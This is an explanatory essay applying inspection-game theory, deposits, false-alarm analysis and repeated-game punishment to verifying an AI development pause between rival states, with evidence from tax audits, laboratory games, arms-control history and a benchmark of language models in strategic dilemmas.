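A public random device can decide whether to inspect. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, imagines a roulette wheel that calls for an inspection with a probability both sides can verify. Two rival states could also choose at random without trusting each other's wheel. Each writes down a secret number from 1 to 100 and seals it in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers and subtract 100 if the total exceeds 100. The result is the number of the data centre to visit. If either side picks its number at random,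 the other can't steer the result.

Another way to commit to an audit policy is to delegate it to someone with different incentives. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as it would under full commitment if it leaves the policy to a manager whose pay depends on aggregate results that everyone can observe. A joint inspectorate could play this role in an AI agreement if it had its own budget and its staff didn't lose their jobs for finding nothing.

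### When the inspector can make only a few visits

An agreement may allow only a few inspections over its lifetime, and the inspected state can count them. Suppose the inspector can make one visit in two months, and the state can attempt one violation in either month. The state gains 1 if it succeeds, loses *b* if the inspector catches it and gets 0 if it complies. Visiting in the first month would let the state cheat safely in the second, but an inspector who always waited would let it cheat safely in the first.

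von Stengel solves such games backwards from the end. If the inspector has already used the visit, the state will cheat in the second month and gain 1. If the inspector still has it, he will use it, and the state will comply. Let *p* now be the chance that he inspects in the first month. A state that cheats in the first month gains 1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses *b* with probability *p*. A state that waits gains 1 only if the visit is gone, which has probability *p*. The inspector makes the two plans equally good by setting

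*(1 − p) − bp = p*, so that *p = 1/(2 + b)*.

If *b* is 1, the inspector visits in the first month with probability one third and otherwise saves the visit for later. The state's expected gain from cheating is also one third, whichever month it chooses.

A three-month game becomes a two-month game after the first month, with either one visit left or none. Repeating this step gives a solution for any length. With *m* visits left for *n* months, the inspector should inspect now with probability

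*p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)*,

where *s(n, m)* is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) · *b*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* months out of *n*.

The inspector usually can't know whether the state has already cheated successfully. Von Stengel shows that these calculations don't require him to know, because his best plan is the same either way, provided the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the state would have gained from it. The gains may differ between violations. In von Stengel's example, a state steals nuclear material several times, and the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb. A state that diverts computing to a secret training run each month may likewise gain little until the run is finished.

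The best timing also depends on what happens after a discovery. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis consider a smuggler who can dump a truckload of toxic waste on each of 20 days and an inspector who can watch him on only one. Legal disposal costs half as much as the penalty. In their model, the smuggler can carry on after he is caught, and the inspector should use his only visit on the first day with probability one half. In von Stengel's version, the first discovery ends the game, and the same costs give a probability of only 1 in 21, because a smuggler who risks all his later chances needs less deterrence. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider von Stengel's version the better model of arms control. It is probably also closer to an AI agreement, since discovery of a breakout would likely end the deal.

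In Gan's game, a state gains 0.7 over compliance by breaking out and loses 1.5 if exposed, so *b* is 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1. An inspector with one visit to make in two months would go in the first month with a probability of 24 percent, and the state could still expect to gain 0.17 by cheating. Von Stengel finds that when the inspector commits to a plan, the state complies while inspections remain and cheats once they run out.

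A fixed inspection rate works better than a fixed number of visits. If an independent draw each month called for an inspection with probability 32 percent, the state would not gain by cheating in either month. This would take an average of 0.64 visits over the two months, fewer than the single visit that failed to deter cheating. That would be enough because the state could never be sure that the inspector had no visits left. The inspectorate would still need enough staff for two visits, in case the draws called for both. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public randomisation device.

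### How many sites to visit

A training run too large for one building might have to occupy several. Suppose a state has declared 100 data centres, a violation must use at least five of them, and an inspection never misses a violation at the site it covers. Inspectors draw *n* centres at random without visiting any of them twice. The chance that they find the violation is

*p = 1 − (95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) × …*, with *n* fractions.

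Each fraction is the chance that the next centre is clean, given that all the earlier ones were.

| Centres visited | Chance of finding the violation |
|---|---|
| 7 | 31% |
| 8 | 35% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 37 | 91% |

Eight visits are therefore enough to pass the 32 percent threshold, and seven fall just short. Near-certain detection would take several times as many.

The number of visits needed depends mainly on the share of sites involved in the violation. With 1,000 declared centres and a violation that needed 50, eight visits would still give about a 34 percent chance of detection. If a violation could fit into a single centre out of 100, inspectors would have to visit 32 of them for a similar chance. A state planning to cheat will use as few sites as it can, so rules that keep individual clusters small help inspectors a lot. If clusters can't be kept small, inspectors should visit large ones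 more often than small ones.

The assumption that inspections never miss is optimistic. If inspectors recognise a violation at only 80 percent of the violating centres they visit, they need ten visits to pass the threshold. But a violation that lasts longer gives them more chances to find it. Eight visits in each of two rounds, with a new random draw for each round, would have a 57 percent chance of finding it. The second round helps only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond.

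The draw must also stay secret until the last moment, or the state could clear out the chosen centres before the inspectors arrive. Dresher warned that a party might also try to make detection less likely by tampering with the set of items from which inspectors draw their sample.

The simplest way for a state to do this is to leave a data centre off the list. The figures above don't cover undeclared sites. If the whole violation takes place at one, inspectors could visit all 100 declared centres and find nothing. Random inspection can stop a state from cheating at declared sites, but inspectors need other sources, such as satellite images or records of chip sales, to find undeclared ones.

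### Evidence from taxpayers

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment that tested much of this theory on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Because officials assigned the audits and letters at random, later differences in reported income show their effects.

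Evasion in the audits was much higher for income that only the taxpayer reported. Banks and employers report some income directly to the tax office, so a taxpayer who omits it contradicts a record the office already has. Other income, such as the earnings of a small business, may appear only in the taxpayer's own return. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* reports an evasion rate of 0.3 percent for income reported by third parties and 37 percent for self-reported income. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, which implies an overall rate of roughly 2 percent.

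*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that low tax evasion in rich countries is due more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. The 37 percent figure supports this, since many of the same people might have looked honest if all their income had come from an employer.

Kleven and colleagues found that people declared substantially more self-reported income after being audited, apparently because they now thought detection more likely. The threat letters also raised declared income, and the effect was larger when the letters stated a higher probability of an audit. This is good evidence that an announced inspection rate can deter cheating, at least when people believe the announcement.

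The result about third parties probably carries over to states better than the result about letters. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could compare a state's chip declaration with manufacturers' sales records and other countries' customs records. However, a Danish employer has little reason to falsify its records for an employee, whereas a state can order a domestic chip maker or power company to falsify theirs. A third party's records are therefore useful for checking a state's declaration only if the state doesn't control that third party.

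The letters worked on thousands of people, most of whom had modest sums at stake. A tax office can accept letters that persuade only most recipients, but an agreement between two rivals fails if either one remains unpersuaded. Unlike a taxpayer, who can't refuse an audit, a government can expel the inspectors. Being inspected could even make a state less likely to comply, because its officials would learn what the inspectors overlook.

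### Evidence from laboratory games

Researchers can set the payoffs in a laboratory experiment to test whether people play the inspection game as theory predicts. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for non-compliance with bonuses for compliance in such an experiment. In each round, a participant acting as a worker chose high or low effort, while another acting as an employer decided whether to pay for an inspection. Standard theory predicts that fines will reduce low effort and, more surprisingly, that bonuses will increase it.

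An employer who has to pay a bonus after finding good work has less reason to look. The same would happen in the game with Gan's payoffs if the inspecting country had to pay the other 0.1 each time a check confirmed compliance. In the new mixed equilibrium, the other country would cheat 40 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. If the inspector had committed to an inspection rate, the bonus would help a little, lowering the rate needed for deterrence from 32 to 30 percent. Rewards for confirmed honesty, which audit theory recommends, therefore make sense only if the inspector can't respond to their cost by inspecting less.

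The fines worked in the experiment. In *Bankers, beware*, a briefing on the results, Nosenzo and colleagues report that bonuses did not encourage workers to work harder, and that employers and workers together earned 19 percent more with fines than with bonuses. Employers gained from the fines, but workers earned less than they did without them.

The loss to workers matters because countries can refuse to join an agreement. In a two-way agreement, each country is both inspector and inspected, so its gains from inspecting may offset its losses from being inspected. A country with much more to inspect than the other will bear more of the risk of penalties and may stay out.

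The experiment supports the idea that a penalty attached to inspection can change what people do, but it can't show that a state would react to the same incentives the same way. Participants played for laboratory earnings over many rounds and could learn from their mistakes, whereas a government might attempt a breakout only once. The experimenters also collected every fine owed, and no comparable authority exists to enforce penalties between two rival states.

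## Penalties, deposits and false accusations

A country caught cheating in Gan's game ends up in the race it would have been in without an agreement. If exposure also brought a further penalty, inspectors could catch fewer violations and still deter them. In his essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) worked out how far a larger penalty can replace detection.

In Becker's model, an offender compares what he can expect from a crime with what he could get by spending his time on something else. If he cares only about the average outcome, deterrence depends on the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. A 10 percent chance of a $1,000 fine costs him $100 on average, and so does a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 fine. The larger fine is cheaper for society because it requires less spending on police and courts, and the fine itself only transfers money.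 Taken to its limit, the argument implies that society should catch very few offenders and fine them enormously.

Becker gives reasons not to go that far. People with judicial experience commonly held that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model this is true only of offenders who like taking risks, and for them, raising the penalty while lowering the chance of detection weakens deterrence. A government tempted by a breakout may well like taking risks. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very harsh. A joint commission could be similarly reluctant to rule against a nuclear power if the ruling would cost that country tens of billions of dollars.

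### Adding a deposit

Suppose each country hands over a deposit, *F*, when it joins, and forfeits it if inspectors find a violation. A country caught cheating now gets *R − F* instead of *R*, so complying pays at least as much as cheating if

*p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R + F)*.

With a deposit of 1.3, the fraction is 0.7/3.5, and the required detection probability falls from 32 to 20 percent. In the earlier example of 100 declared data centres, five of them in violation, inspectors would need to visit five centres instead of eight.

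Larger deposits add less and less. Raising the deposit from 1.3 to 10 lowers the share of violations inspectors must catch by only another 14 points, to 6 percent. For a government that values a breakout at 10, a deposit of 1.3 barely helps, since inspectors would still need to catch 73 percent of violations. Lowering that share to 32 percent would take a deposit of about 14.6, nearly ten times what the country gains from the agreement.

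### When inspectors accuse a compliant country

Gan assumes that every finding is true. Real inspectors will sometimes accuse a country that has kept its word, and if the other side believes them, the innocent country loses its deposit and finds itself back in the race. With a false alarm rate of *α*, complying is then worth *C − α(C − R + F)* on average. Cheating has to be worth no more than that, which requires

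*p ≥ [(T − C) + α(C − R + F)] / (T − R + F)*.

At a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a deposit of 1.3, the threshold is 0.84/3.5, or 24 percent. The same condition can be written as

*p ≥ α + (1 − α) · (T − C) / (T − R + F)*,

where the last fraction is the threshold without false alarms. A very large deposit shrinks that fraction almost to nothing, but *α* remains. Inspectors must therefore accuse cheaters more often than they accuse compliant countries, whatever the penalty. If they accused both equally often, a country would face the same risk either way and might as well cheat.

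The economics of law enforcement has a similar result. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, consider a fine *f* that courts sometimes impose on the innocent, with probability *ε*<sub>C</sub>, and sometimes fail to impose on the guilty, with probability *ε*<sub>A</sub>. If the authorities examine a fraction *p* of people, breaking the law adds only

*(1 − ε<sub>A</sub> − ε<sub>C</sub>) · p · f*

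to what a person can expect to pay. If each error has a probability of 10 percent, a fine of 100 deters no better than an error-free fine of 80. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence exactly as much as wrongful acquittals, a point that Polinsky and Shavell credit to the economist Ivan Png.

Errors can also make people too careful. If a rule sets a standard of care and the authorities measure care imprecisely, people often do more than the standard requires to reduce the risk of being wrongly found in violation. A laboratory that distrusted the inspectors' meter would stay far enough below the training limit to allow for the meter's errors as well as hardware failures.

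### The largest penalty a country will accept

A country that means to comply also has to consider what happens if inspectors wrongly accuse it. It will join only if compliance, with that risk included, pays at least as much as the race:

*(1 − α)C + α(R − F) ≥ R*.

Solving for the deposit gives

*F ≤ (C − R)(1 − α) / α*.

The largest acceptable deposit is 28.5 when the false alarm rate is 5 percent, and 6 when it is 20 percent. The table combines this limit with the detection threshold.

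| Deposit | Detection needed with no false alarms | With 5% false alarms | With 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 35% | 45% |
| 1.3 | 20% | 24% | 36% |
| 4 | 11% | 16% | 29% |
| 10 | 6% | 10% | The country stays out |

Heavy penalties therefore need accurate tests. Deterring an ambitious government from cheating takes a deposit of 14.6, which countries with no intention of cheating would accept only if the test's false alarm rate is below about 9 percent.

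The limit on the deposit is tighter than it looks because *α* is the chance of a wrong accusation over the whole agreement, not at a single visit. Suppose inspectors visit eight data centres and one wrong finding at any of them forfeits the deposit. In the earlier example, declared chip use looked suspicious at 10 percent of compliant centres. If inspectors rely on that signal alone, a compliant country has a 57 percent chance of losing its deposit and would refuse any deposit above 1.1, so even the modest 1.3 is too high. If a finding also requires suspicious power readings, the false alarm rate per centre falls to 1 percent, the chance of losing the deposit over eight visits falls to about 8 percent, and the largest acceptable deposit rises to roughly 18. These figures assume that errors at different centres are unrelated.

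Each country also suffers if inspectors wrongly accuse its rival, since the race resumes in that case too. Allowing for this lowers the largest acceptable deposit from 28.5 to about 27 at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and from 6 to 4.8 at 20 percent. These limits are based on average outcomes, so governments that dislike risk will accept only smaller deposits. Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that because law-abiding people often far outnumber offenders, reducing their risk from mistaken fines can justify much smaller fines.

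Two changes would loosen the limit. Inspectors could investigate a suspicious result before anyone loses money, perhaps by returning to the site with a different kind of test. This takes time, which may be short in a breakout. The agreement could also reward membership, perhaps with access to shared safety research. At 20 percent false alarms, every 0.1 that membership adds to a country's payoff raises the deposit it can accept by 0.5. Threatening tariffs against countries that stay out would have a similar effect by making refusal worse.

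### Parties that can't pay

A penalty deters only up to the amount the party can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident but will treat it as costing only $30,000, because a court can't take more than he has. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on its safety.

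Strict liability, discussed earlier, gives a company with few assets little reason to take care, because care only reduces the chance that it will have to pay, and it has little to lose. Shavell shows that a fault rule, which frees a company from liability if it meets the required standard, can lead it to take proper care even when its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. For a small AI developer, a clear standard with full protection for those who meet it may work better than liability for damages it could not pay.

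A legislator can also penalise the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10 percent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. If the owner is fined only after a rupture, the fine has to be $10 million. If he is fined for using the tank, whether or not it ruptures, $1 million deters him equally well, and he is more likely to be able to pay it. Similarly, a fine for an unapproved training run can be much smaller than the damage the resulting model might do.

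With AI, there may also be nobody left who can pay a penalty or collect it. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one country advances alone and 40 percent if both do. A country destroyed by its own model can't pay a fine. If its breakout succeeds, its rivals may no longer be strong enough to make it pay, so Gan's game allows no punishment afterwards. Someone must therefore already be able to collect the penalty before the breakout begins.

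### Who holds the money, and can the holder be trusted?

A deposit paid in advance meets that requirement, but if the rival holds it and may spend it after a violation, the rival gains from a false accusation. An accuser who brought down the agreement would get the race payoff of 1.0 plus the deposit. With a deposit of 1.3, that makes 2.3, slightly less than the 2.5 from continued compliance. With any deposit above 1.5, a false accusation would yield more than compliance. Forfeited money should therefore go to a purpose that benefits neither side much, or at least the rival shouldn't receive all of it.

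A bank in a third country has less reason to lie, but it has to obey its own government. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and a government asked to leave a large sum abroad will remember that. The parties could require two of three keyholders to approve any payment, with each side appointing one and both agreeing on the third. This would protect the deposit against either party acting alone, but the country where the bank is could still freeze it.

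A party can pledge something other than money. In *Credible Commitments*, an article about using hostages to support trade, Williamson (1983) distinguishes threats, which one side uses to seek an advantage, from commitments, which both sides use to safeguard their relationship. He finds both mainly where parties have made specialised investments that they can't reverse. A hostage here is something of value that one party puts at risk to make its promise believable. It works best if the giver values it highly and the holder has little use for it, because the holder then gains little by inventing a violation.

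AI chips are an awkward hostage by that standard. Each country could place some of its chips in a neutral country and use them remotely for as long as it complied. After a violation, the host would only need to disconnect them. But the host might want the chips for itself, and they would lose value every year as newer chips came out, so the countries would have to keep adding to the pledge. Placing the chips in the rival's territory would be worse, because seizing them would help the rival in the race that followed.

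Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for risks beyond its own assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, he can expect to pay only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, which gives him more reason to consider whether the activity is worth it. People in his position seldom buy such cover voluntarily, because much of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on their victims.

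Insurance also makes people more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions and lower the premium for them. Reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point then saves the insured person $500, compared with $100 without insurance. If the insurer can't observe precautions, insurance reduces care, because someone else will pay for the harm. In that case, Shavell finds that it may be better to require a minimum level of assets, although this shuts out some people with little money whose activity would have done more good than harm. In AI, such a requirement could shut out small laboratories.

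Insurance suits accidents at companies much better than secret decisions by governments. An insurer has a reason to inspect a laboratory closely because its own money is at stake, but insurance is a poor safeguard against a breakout. If the policy covers penalties for deliberate violations, the cheating party no longer pays them. If it doesn't, the party's assets again limit what it can pay. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Gan considers.

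Losing access to chips or markets can cost a developer far more than any sum it could deposit, and nobody has to collect a payment. The countries that make the chips or buy the services would impose this penalty. Their companies lose sales when they enforce a ban, which gives them a reason not to, but a country that wants to protect its industry may welcome an excuse to impose one. The threat is also weaker if a supplier has already stopped selling its best chips, because it then has less to withhold. A ban on new chips doesn't affect those already installed, so it can't stop a breakout that a country can finish with its existing stock.

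### How much the European Union can fine

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act caps fines for companies that offer general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap once turnover passes 500 million euros. Because the cap grows with the company, it largely avoids the problem of companies being unable to pay.

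The fine may still be small compared with the gain from breaking the rules. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days of revenue. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. If breaking the rules let it release a model early and earn an extra 2 billion, it would keep 1.4 billion even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. If it had an even chance of being caught, the maximum fine would deter only violations worth up to 300 million.

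Nobody knows what a decisive lead in AI would be worth, and Gan admits that the value his example assigns to strategic control is not based on evidence. But a company that believed it could dominate a large industry for even a few months would almost certainly expect to gain at least eleven days' turnover, the size of the maximum fine. The fine is therefore better suited to deterring missing documents and skipped evaluations than a secret attempt to get ahead.

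The Act also departs from strict liability, because the European Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission's stronger power is to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, since losing European customers for a year could cost a developer far more than 3 percent of its turnover. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to impose these fines only from August 2026, so it is too early to know whether they deter companies.

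### Describing penalties to language models

Companies and governments may come to let AI systems negotiate or make decisions for them, and it would then matter whether those systems respond to penalties. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models behave in 1,535 invented dilemmas, such as a defence minister's choice between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their deployment. Each dilemma had two players with two choices each and was one of six kinds of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Gan's race. Across 15 models, 61 percent of choices gave the two players the highest combined payoff, but only 47 percent did in the prisoner's dilemma.

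Cobben and colleagues then told six models that one of five mechanisms was in place: an exchange of messages, a binding contract, a contract with penalties, side payments, or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each player. Every mechanism raised the share of socially best choices above its starting level of 62 percent, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for plain contracts to 31 for the mediator.

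That ranking is strange if the models were responding to incentives. A mediator who only gives advice doesn't change any payoffs, so a self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma should ignore the advice and advance. Advice can help in some of the other games, where both players want to coordinate and need only a hint about how. But a binding contract ought to achieve more than advice, and it achieved the least. The models may simply have been following a recommendation from someone the prompt described as trustworthy.

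Two of the mechanisms, contracts and messages, backfired in the game of Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve and the worst outcome is that neither does. Models often drove straight on when told that the other player would swerve. Mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with messages.

The mechanisms existed only as text added to the prompt. No model lost anything by breaking a contract, and no inspector could miss a violation or accuse the wrong player. The experiment therefore can't show how large a penalty would have to be, or how often it would have to be imposed. Models did become more self-interested when the prompt gave the payoffs as numbers, and their share of socially best choices fell by about 11 percentage points on average. Penalties might influence such models more than moral appeals would, but testing that would require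 changing the payoffs and checking whether the models' choices change too.

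## Agreements between rivals with no court above them

Rival powers may trust nobody to hold a deposit, and no court can make them pay a fine, but each can still punish the other by ending their cooperation. In Gan's game, the punishment has to come before a breakout succeeds, because a successful breakout settles the contest. Many violations would be much less decisive. A government that exceeds a limit this year may gain from it, but it will face the same rival next year, and the rival can then stop cooperating.

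### How the future deters cheating

Suppose the two countries play Gan's game once a year, with the same four payoffs each time. (The original payoffs describe a whole contest, so this is a different game with the same numbers.) Let *δ* be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff. If *δ* is 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today. The weight is lower if the government is impatient or doubts the agreement will last another year.

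Both countries pause until one discovers that the other has cheated. After that they race forever, a threat that game theorists call a *grim trigger*. A country that always complies gets *C* every year, which is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A country that cheats for one year gets *T* that year. With probability *p* its rival finds out, and it gets *R* in every later year. Otherwise cooperation continues. Cheating therefore gains *T* − *C* once and loses an average of *p*(*C* − *R*) in each later year. Those later years together have a weight of *δ* + *δ*² + … = *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so complying pays at least as much if

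*p ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × (T − C)/(C − R)*.

With the example payoffs, the last fraction is 0.7/1.5, so the required detection probability is 5 percent if *δ* is 0.9 and 47 percent if *δ* is 0.5. If *δ* is below about 0.32, even certain detection is not enough, because the cheater keeps its first year's gain.

The threat also fails if both sides know when their dealings will end. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in the last year, so both will race then. They therefore have no future cooperation to protect in the year before, so they will race that year too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A treaty with a fixed end date therefore needs a real prospect of renewal.

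In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a related result for two AI firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. In their model, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading model gets ahead of safety research. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately and the risk stays below a certain ceiling, the threat to race forever can hold both to a safe pace if and only if each earns at least as much from that pace as from racing.

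### Punishing the innocent for a limited time

The threat of permanent punishment does no harm if inspectors never make mistakes, because nobody cheats and nobody has to carry it out. But if inspectors wrongly report a violation in 5 percent of years, two countries that always comply have only a 36 percent chance of still cooperating after 20 years.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to restrict output and can't sue each other for breaking the agreement. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so a low price may mean that somebody cheated or that customers bought less. In their model, the firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a threshold. If it falls below, they fight a price war for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output. This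 threat deters all cheating, so every price war punishes innocent firms. The price wars are still necessary, because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences.

The two countries could likewise race for *L* years after a reported violation and then pause again. Let *α* and *p* now be the yearly false alarm rate and detection probability. Write *K* for *δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*^*L*, the combined weight of the punishment years. Complying then pays at least as much as cheating if

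*p ≥ α + [(T − C)/(C − R)] × (1/K + α)*.

A longer punishment raises *K* and lowers the detection probability that inspectors need. It also makes each false alarm more harmful to both countries. The table assumes a *δ* of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Length of the race after a report | Detection needed | Average yearly payoff if both comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 2.44 |
| 3 years | 26% | 2.34 |
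| 10 years | 15% | 2.16 |
| Permanent | 13% | 2.03 |

If inspectors catch 30 percent of violations, three years of racing is enough punishment, and each country does better by 0.3 a year than it would under permanent punishment.

In papers of 1986 and 1990, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti worked out the best scheme a group can use when its signals are noisy. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation of the cartel case. Reacting to more signals with a milder punishment usually wastes value, because the additional signals distinguish good conduct from bad less reliably. The best cartel punishes only the most incriminating prices, but does so severely, with a chance of returning to full cooperation afterwards.

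A signal is also more useful if it points to a particular party. A sudden rise in the world price of AI chips might suggest a secret training run but wouldn't show whose it was, so the only possible punishment would hurt everyone. Power readings from one country's data centres point to a suspect, so the agreement can shift benefits from the suspect to the other side instead of destroying them. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin showed in 1994 that if signals can distinguish one party's cheating from another's, sufficiently patient parties can come close to full cooperation even when the signals are noisy.

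People may punish for longer than the theory recommends. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory test of Green and Porter's theory and a competing one, found that monitoring was key to helping participants collude, but that permanent price wars described their behaviour better than temporary ones. An agreement that relies on a limited punishment should therefore probably state in advance when the punishment ends.

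Three years of racing would leave both countries with more capable models, so the next pause would start from a more dangerous point, a problem that cartels don't have. Reversible penalties, such as sanctions, would avoid this. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of the Iran nuclear deal, which allowed other parties to restore sanctions if Iran broke it and to lift them again if Iran reversed the violation. The more common punishment is to leave the treaty, which ends the agreement and means negotiating a new one from the beginning.

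Egel and Vaynman also show that rivals have often tolerated violations. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States stayed in the treaty and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, two years before the two sides dealt with the earlier violations. But reversible penalties can't prevent a party from leaving for reasons other than a violation. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that the United States abandoned the Iran deal while Iran was complying with it.

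### Evidence that only one side has seen

Cartel members all see the same price, so they know when a price war begins and when it should end. Governments often rely on evidence they keep secret. Suppose American intelligence reports a secret Chinese training run and the United States resumes development. If the report was wrong, China sees an unprovoked violation and responds. Each government must then guess whether the other is punishing or cheating, and they have no common date for stopping.

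Secret evidence also weakens the motive to punish. A government that trusts the agreement to deter cheating will treat an alarm as a probable mistake. For example, it might think there is a 1 percent chance that its rival cheated this year. If its sources catch 30 percent of violations and raise false alarms in 5 percent of years without violations, an alarm raises that chance to only about 6 percent. Since the rival doesn't know about the alarm, the government can ignore it and keep the benefits of cooperation. But if both governments ignore such alarms, either can cheat without being punished.

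A joint inspectorate that reports its findings to both sides at once would solve much of this problem. Egel and Vaynman note that a government can share information from treaty monitoring more easily than intelligence, because sharing monitoring information doesn't reveal the government's own sources. Beginning with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, agreements between Washington and Moscow have set up joint commissions to discuss irregularities.

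Ending a race also requires shared information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster even though each would prefer that both stop, because a firm that stops alone can't expect its rival to follow in time. Faster detection can also prevent early stopping when the firms trust each other only moderately, because each may prefer to wait until it can confirm that the other has stopped. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still. The model assumes that stopping is permanent. Governments could restart, which makes stopping first less risky but also less convincing.

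### When both sides would rather forgive

Once a violation comes to light, the injured country gets 1.0 a year if it restarts development and 0.6 if it waits while the cheater advances. But it could do better still by forgiving, since each country gets 2.5 if both return to the pause. A government that expects forgiveness can cheat for a year, collect 3.2 and then go back to cooperating, so the threat of a permanent race no longer deters it.

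An agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if none of its punishments is worse for both parties than going straight back to cooperation. The injured party must therefore do at least as well from the punishment as from forgiving. In the example, the agreement could require the cheater to pause for a year while the injured country advances. The injured country then gets 3.2, so it has no reason to forgive. The cheater gets 0.6, but it would do worse by refusing, because advancing would gain it 0.4 that year and it would still have to pause for a year afterward.

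A cheater that expects this punishment loses 1.9 in the year after it is exposed. With a *δ* of 0.9, inspectors need to catch 41 percent of violations if the penance lasts one year, or 22 percent if it lasts two. Both figures are far above the 5 percent that would be enough if everyone believed that a permanent race would follow.

A penance rewards false accusations, as a deposit held by the rival does, because the accuser gains 0.7 from each year of it. Independent inspectors would therefore have to decide when a penance is due. A government may also refuse to stand still while its rival advances if it fears that the rival's lead could be permanent.

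### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The economist Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to environmental treaties. By Gan's summary, he argues that these treaties work when their terms make both joining and complying self-enforcing. Punishment is especially difficult when a treaty protects something everyone shares. If one country leaves a climate treaty, the others could retaliate by polluting more, but they probably wouldn't, because they would also hurt themselves.

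The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used a different punishment. Its members agreed to ban trade with non-members in the restricted chemicals and in some products containing them. Members had their own reason to enforce the ban, since it stopped manufacturers from avoiding the limits by moving to a non-member country and exporting from there.

Such a ban puts more pressure on countries outside the treaty as more countries join. Suppose a country saves 5 by staying out but loses 0.1 for every member it can no longer trade with. It will stay out if the treaty has 20 members and join if it has 60. Nearly every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, though the trade measures were probably not the only reason. A fund helped developing countries with their costs, and chemical companies found substitutes, whereas a lead in AI has no comparable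 substitute.

Members of an AI agreement could similarly refuse to sell chips or computing services to countries outside it. This might persuade a country that depends on members for both to join. It would do less to hold the United States and China to an agreement with each other, since each has a large domestic industry.

### Developers who promise to be safe

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether AI developers' promises to work safely can be effective when only the developers who make them can be punished for unsafe work. In its model, 100 developers meet in pairs and race for a large prize. At each step, a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them, which makes it 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won. Developers tend to copy those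 who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

With these numbers, the developers as a group are better off taking precautions when the risk of disaster is above 33 percent. But without promises or punishment, they learn to skip precautions when the risk is below 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, each developer's interest conflicts with the group's.

In one model, before two developers start, they can promise each other to take precautions, and the promise counts only if both make it. Some developers keep their promises, some break them and others openly refuse to make any. One strategy is to keep the promise if the other developer made it too, skip precautions if it refused, and punish it if it broke its promise. The punishment slows the cheater down but may also slow the punisher. In a second version of the model, an outside institution punishes cheaters instead.

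When the risk was low, developers who openly refused to promise came to dominate. In the lower part of the conflict range, those who promised and punished cheats came to dominate instead. At higher risks, most developers took precautions without needing a promise. Institutional punishment produced similar levels of safety. When Han and colleagues removed the promises and punished all unsafe development, they also suppressed risk-taking at low risk, when it would have benefited the developers as a group. Some cheats survived if punishing took a lot of resources relative to its effect.

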